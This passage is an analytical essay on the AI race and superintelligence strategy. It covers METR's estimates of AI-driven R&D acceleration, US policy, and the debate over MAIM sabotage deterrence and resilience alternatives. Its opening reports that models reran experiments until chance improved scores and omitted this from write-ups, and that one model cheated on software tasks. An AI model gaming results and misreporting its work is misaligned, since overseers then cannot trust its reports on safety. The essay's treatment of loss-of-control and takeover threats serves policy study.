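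Both models also misled the researchers by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then mostly or entirely leaving this out of their write-ups. The evaluation group METR had separately caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, AISN. This matters for control as well as speed because, in a recursion, people would depend on AI systems to report honestly whether the next generation was safe, and they would have less and less time to check.

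The overall effect on speed is already noticeable. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated rate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

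A doubling is much less than the tenfold speedup in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and people still direct the research. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a government waits for proof of a recursion before writing rules, it may have very little time to write them.

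### Would a lead or the companies' own caution be enough?

A sceptic can accept all these measurements and still think the danger is overrated. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, expect people to remain in control as AI spreads. Progress might also slow as easy improvements run out or experiments become more expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues don't have strong evidence that a recursion would usually end in disaster, but disaster doesn't have to be likely for their argument against racing to hold. Even a 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe would justify a good deal of testing.

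Others argue that a clear lead is the best protection, because a country two years ahead can spend one of those years on safety. This is plausible, but it is a reason to lengthen the lead, and unrestricted chip sales would probably shorten it. A national lead also does little to reduce the pressure on a company whose closest competitor is in the same country. Someone would have to make the leading companies use the time for safety, or at least ensure that none of them would fall behind the others by doing so.

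The harder problem for critics of racing is that China may race whatever America does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. Only the order of these numbers matters, but the danger of racing could change it. If racing alone is risky enough to be worth less than 3, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too.

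Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and they argue that one country's racing makes the other more likely to race. They also doubt that the winner would gain complete domination. Their strongest point is that a government can influence its rival. Their case is weaker if neither side can see what the other is doing, because a country that holds back, wrongly expecting its rival to do the same, ends up with nothing.

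Companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, including lawsuits and lost customers. But the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters, and a cautious company may expect a less cautious one to overtake it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to doubt that companies' own incentives are enough. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

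Brian Jackson of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, questions whether safety makes a country lose the race. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that countries are also running a marathon, in which the winner accumulates the most benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technological systems will sometimes fail however carefully people run them. A country that recovers well could overtake the one that built the best AI first, because small advantages in resilience compound.

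For example, a country that gains 10% a year from AI but loses 4% to accidents falls behind one that gains 8% and loses 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the argument works only for accidents that a country survives. It would also fail if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent dominance, because the race would end there. But for the ordinary failures of the next few years, Jackson gives a government that cares only about beating China a good reason to want some rules.

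### How closely US policy has followed the strategy

The Trump administration began with a nearly hands-off approach to AI testing. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the Biden order that had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. In its AI Action Plan that July, subtitled "Winning the Race", the White House promised to remove regulations that hinder AI. It also wanted federal experts to evaluate leading models for national security risks, but it didn't require developers to submit to tests. California went further in September 2025 with a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

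In June 2026 the administration combined a voluntary framework for developers with its order against Anthropic. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that on 26 June the public still had no access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI was limiting the launch of its own new model. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5. According to AISN, both companies said they were working with it on "a repeatable process for future model releases". A developer that has seen a competitor's best model become unavailable for weeks has a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary process.

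The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 was voluntary too. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards will be. The accord still goes well beyond a hands-off strategy, in which the government would not even ask companies to take such steps.

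US chip export policy has swung back and forth but has never become hands-off. The Trump administration withdrew Biden's diffusion rule in May 2025. In July it reversed its April restrictions on the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% share for the government. The AI Action Plan had called for stricter enforcement and for location checks on advanced chips, which Superintelligence Strategy also recommends. Charging for exceptions is still a form of control, but the fee doesn't reduce the chips' military or commercial value to China.

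The US government has come closest to the hands-off strategy in its policy on open weights. The AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish model weights, partly so that the world would build on American models. Even Biden's diffusion rule exempted published weights, and it covered closed weights only for very large models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic concerned a model with unpublished weights, so it largely did not change this policy.

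The administration has also begun talking to China about the AI race. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. These talks are modest evidence for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that rivals can influence each other. An incident channel could help after an accident, but neither government would learn from it that the other was about to start a recursion.

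## Deterrence by threat of sabotage as the alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They don't expect talks or promises alone to stop such a race. They also arrive at this proposal partly by ruling out the hands-off strategy, a voluntary halt by everyone, and an attempt by one state to win outright, the last two of which they think would fail.

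### Why not a halt or a monopoly?

Under the moratorium strategy, states would voluntarily stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests detected dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want those capabilities, so detecting them would give states a reason to continue. They also argue that a treaty wouldn't help because no state could check that the others were complying, so each would keep working for fear that the others were doing so in secret.

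This counts only against a voluntary halt. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals can see a chip factory more easily than they can judge what a model can do. Abecassis also recalls Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. An early halt would delay more of AI's benefits, but states could enforce it with the same threats that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

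Hendrycks accepts part of this. In September 2025, he and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). They write that wary rivals would probably reject a voluntary halt without a robust way to detect and stop violations. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could provide one. An enforced moratorium and their own proposal therefore differ mainly in how far states would let AI development go before stopping it.

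The monopoly strategy is for one project to gain sole control of advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that satellites would spot such a project and that China would attack it rather than wait to see whether America dominated the world or lost control of the AI.

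Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that China would carry out such sabotage, because it would have to risk war over a technology that didn't yet exist. States have rarely launched preventive strikes, even when the strategic case was good. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that Washington could refuse to be intimidated and instead promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than mutual threats of sabotage without agreed limits.

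Hendrycks and colleagues reject the monopoly strategy because they expect rivals to attack, and their own proposal, deterrence, works only if rivals would attack. If Mowshowitz is right that China would not attack, both their case against monopoly and their case for deterrence are weaker.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). A state's superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether or not the state kept control of it, so those rivals have a reason to disable the project. A state that foresees this sabotage expects its bid for dominance to fail, so it doesn't make one.

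MAIM resembles MAD only loosely, because MAD deters a nuclear attack through the certainty of retaliation, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before the rival can use its superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Because of this difference, MAIM doesn't need to meet some of the seven conditions that Wildeford and Delaney say made MAD work. For example, a state doesn't have to survive a first strike and hit back, and a saboteur can deter others even if nobody can prove who did it. But the list also includes a clear trigger, good visibility, a high chance of success and a shared understanding of the rules, and a state that plans to strike first needs those at least as much as one that plans to retaliate.

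*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves up to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. A state that starts on the lower rungs can show that it is serious before anyone dies, and it gives its rival a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose measures to make mistakes less likely and less deadly. States would tell each other which projects they would attack, with an intelligence recursion as the main example. They would build large data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps using AI, would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services. The goal is a slow recursion that several states supervise together, with very little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM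 only has to last "for some years", until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says MAIM already describes the situation AI superpowers are in. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed by the same authors, says only that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime". The second claim is easier to defend. In April 2025, Abecassis asked why nobody could yet observe threats or sabotage against AI projects, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might escape notice, but a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. At most, the great powers already had the means to establish MAIM.

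### Can a government be hands-off and still rely on MAIM?

A chart in *Superintelligence Strategy* lists nonproliferation as the remedy for terrorism and MAIM as the remedy for loss of control over a recursion. This division makes sense, since a terrorist who runs a downloaded model on rented chips has no giant data centre to sabotage and may not be deterred by the threat of sabotage anyway. MAIM therefore addresses only the objections to the hands-off strategy that concern the race, and not the objection that open weights could enable engineered pandemics.

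In a crude sense, a government could leave AI developers alone at home and rely on foreign sabotage to prevent the worst outcomes. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty, and a rival doesn't need Washington's permission to spy on an American company.

Deterrence is difficult under the hands-off strategy because companies decide whether to start a recursion. A company might fear losing its data centre, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a war and might expect the armed forces to protect it. If Beijing warned Washington about a project, the warning would achieve nothing unless the government had the power to make the company stop, and using that power would mean abandoning the hands-off strategy. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects the US government to take a more active role if China starts sabotaging American projects.

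A hands-off government could still threaten sabotage, but it also couldn't offer most of the measures meant to make MAIM safer. It can't promise inspections of projects that developers don't have to disclose, and it can't control where data centres are built without restricting developers.

A better argument for combining the two is that selling chips to China and publishing weights would give China less reason to attack. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that a rival fears the gap between its own AI and the leader's, and even counts the theft of model weights as a form of maiming because it narrows that gap. Chip sales and published weights would narrow it too. This is a real advantage of the hands-off strategy, but these policies also have serious drawbacks. More projects could start a recursion, and terrorists could download the same models. Even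 a small lead might become a large one if a recursion progressed fast enough.

MAIM is also in some tension with the nonproliferation part of Superintelligence Strategy. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM may not want AI companies to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see into projects and be able to disrupt them without missiles. But nonproliferation requires companies to keep model weights away from terrorists. Security that stops terrorists but not Chinese intelligence may be achievable, since their resources differ so much. However, if a government steals the weights, they could then leak from that government too.

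### Would rivals recognise the danger in time?

Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three steps. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a near-total loss of power if America alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happened, he gives a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how the prediction can be improbable even if each step is more likely than not.

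The first requirement is that governments believe in superintelligence before anyone has built it. A RAND exercise suggests that such beliefs matter a great deal. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. But Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither America nor China seems to be thinking this way so far. Most reports he has seen describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

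Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks they are right. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country could gain total dominance at any single moment. Erica Lonergan is more dismissive, and her *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) presents the MAIM proposal as an example of the hype about military AI.

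Hendrycks and Khoja answer that strategic thinking adapts, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is true, but governments had seen Hiroshima by the time they adopted MAD, whereas under MAIM they would have to risk war based on a forecast.

A government can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it detects the project. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two possible errors. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for dominance. Or they might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips and so leaves little for satellites to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, even though it was a commercial product rather than a secret weapon. China could also spread false information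 to make its AI look weaker than it is.

A recursion is also difficult to monitor as a red line. Companies automate research gradually, as OpenAI's figures for 2026 show, so Beijing could not tell from the trend which day to act. Abecassis adds that by the time AI systems can do the research alone, they may be very close to producing something decisive.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Ambiguity can deter, but everybody would know if the power grid went down, whereas one more automated experiment would look much like the last, so a developer could gradually go too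 far without noticing.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that the plan to get them is circular. A state is supposed to demand inspections by threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, yet it needs inspections to know which projects are dangerous. This is less of a problem while espionage is easy, because a spy's report could justify a demand for inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". The problem would grow as companies improved their security, which they have good reasons to do anyway.

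### Could sabotage stop a project without starting a war?

Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually only delay AI projects. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and they can shut down machines before an attack spreads. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected just 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, America and China sabotage each other's projects and both keep going, though he admits the sample is small. Mowshowitz isn't sure what a few months of delay would achieve.

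Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres that are hard to bury, and on a chip supply chain that a great power could block for months or years. Mazarr replies that there are hundreds of targets and that neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons. The two sides may be imagining different tasks. Delaying one leading project is much easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry, but it is enough only if no other project is close behind.

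In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within a week of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more basic problem. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and gets sabotaged, so it may as well keep going.

Suppose a state expects to gain G from a successful bid and to lose C if sabotage stops it, both compared with not trying, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. The bid is worthwhile if (1 − q)G is greater than qC, so deterrence requires C to be greater than G(1 − q)/q. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the loss must exceed only a ninth of the gain. If it works half the time, the loss must exceed the whole gain, and if it works one time in five, the loss must exceed four times the gain. Under Rehman and colleagues' assumption, C is zero, so only perfectly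 reliable sabotage would deter a state.

Their assumption is probably too strong. MAIM is aimed at recursions and similar bids for dominance, so a state that held back could keep its ordinary AI industry, which a physical attack might destroy. The prize is also smaller, at least for a government that takes the danger of losing control seriously. But the algebra supports Abecassis's warning that if sabotage is unreliable and the prize is world dominance, states would have to threaten much wider punishment, which makes an uncontrolled war more likely.

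Such a war could also begin with a limited attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to accept American superintelligence rather than try to stop it. Arnold describes the opposite danger, that each side tries to strike first because it expects the other to strike. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

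Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. They argue that a frightened government may attack under any doctrine, so clear warnings and gradual escalation that starts with minor actions are better than panic. Threats also help against a rival that keeps racing, they add, because the rival has to spend money on protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Other states could then consider "sober next steps".

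This is persuasive if superintelligence would bring sudden dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also count preventive war among its risks. But Hendrycks and Khoja go beyond describing existing fears and want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, governments that adopted those norms would make war more likely to prevent a sudden dominance that was never going to happen. The next steps against a determined rival are presumably higher on the escalation ladder, where it is hardest to keep the conflict limited.

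### Stability through resilience

An argument by elimination works only if it considers every option, and RAND researchers have since proposed another. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that America prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The government would make the country's AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

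Mazarr proposes a similar alternative, with the addition of formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI projects. He argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence was stable when neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay able to strike first.

The two approaches therefore lead to opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja find a heavily protected project alarming because rivals can no longer stop it, while Frelinger and Mueller think protection reduces tension because a country that can survive an attack has less reason to launch one. Each position is reasonable under a different assumption about what happens to the country that comes second. Resilience is much the safer policy if that country can catch up or defend itself, but if a recursion would give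 the winner permanent dominance within months, fortifying a data centre mainly protects the winner's bid for that dominance.

Rideout is also easier to combine with the hands-off strategy than MAIM is. A government could strengthen its power grid, pay companies to disperse their computers and build defences against new weapons without restricting what developers build or publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar resilience against terrorism. But these measures would not stop a company from starting a recursion. Mazarr's version of resilience includes work on AI alignment and control, which might make a loss of control less likely. If one happened anyway, hardened data centres could make the AI harder to switch off.
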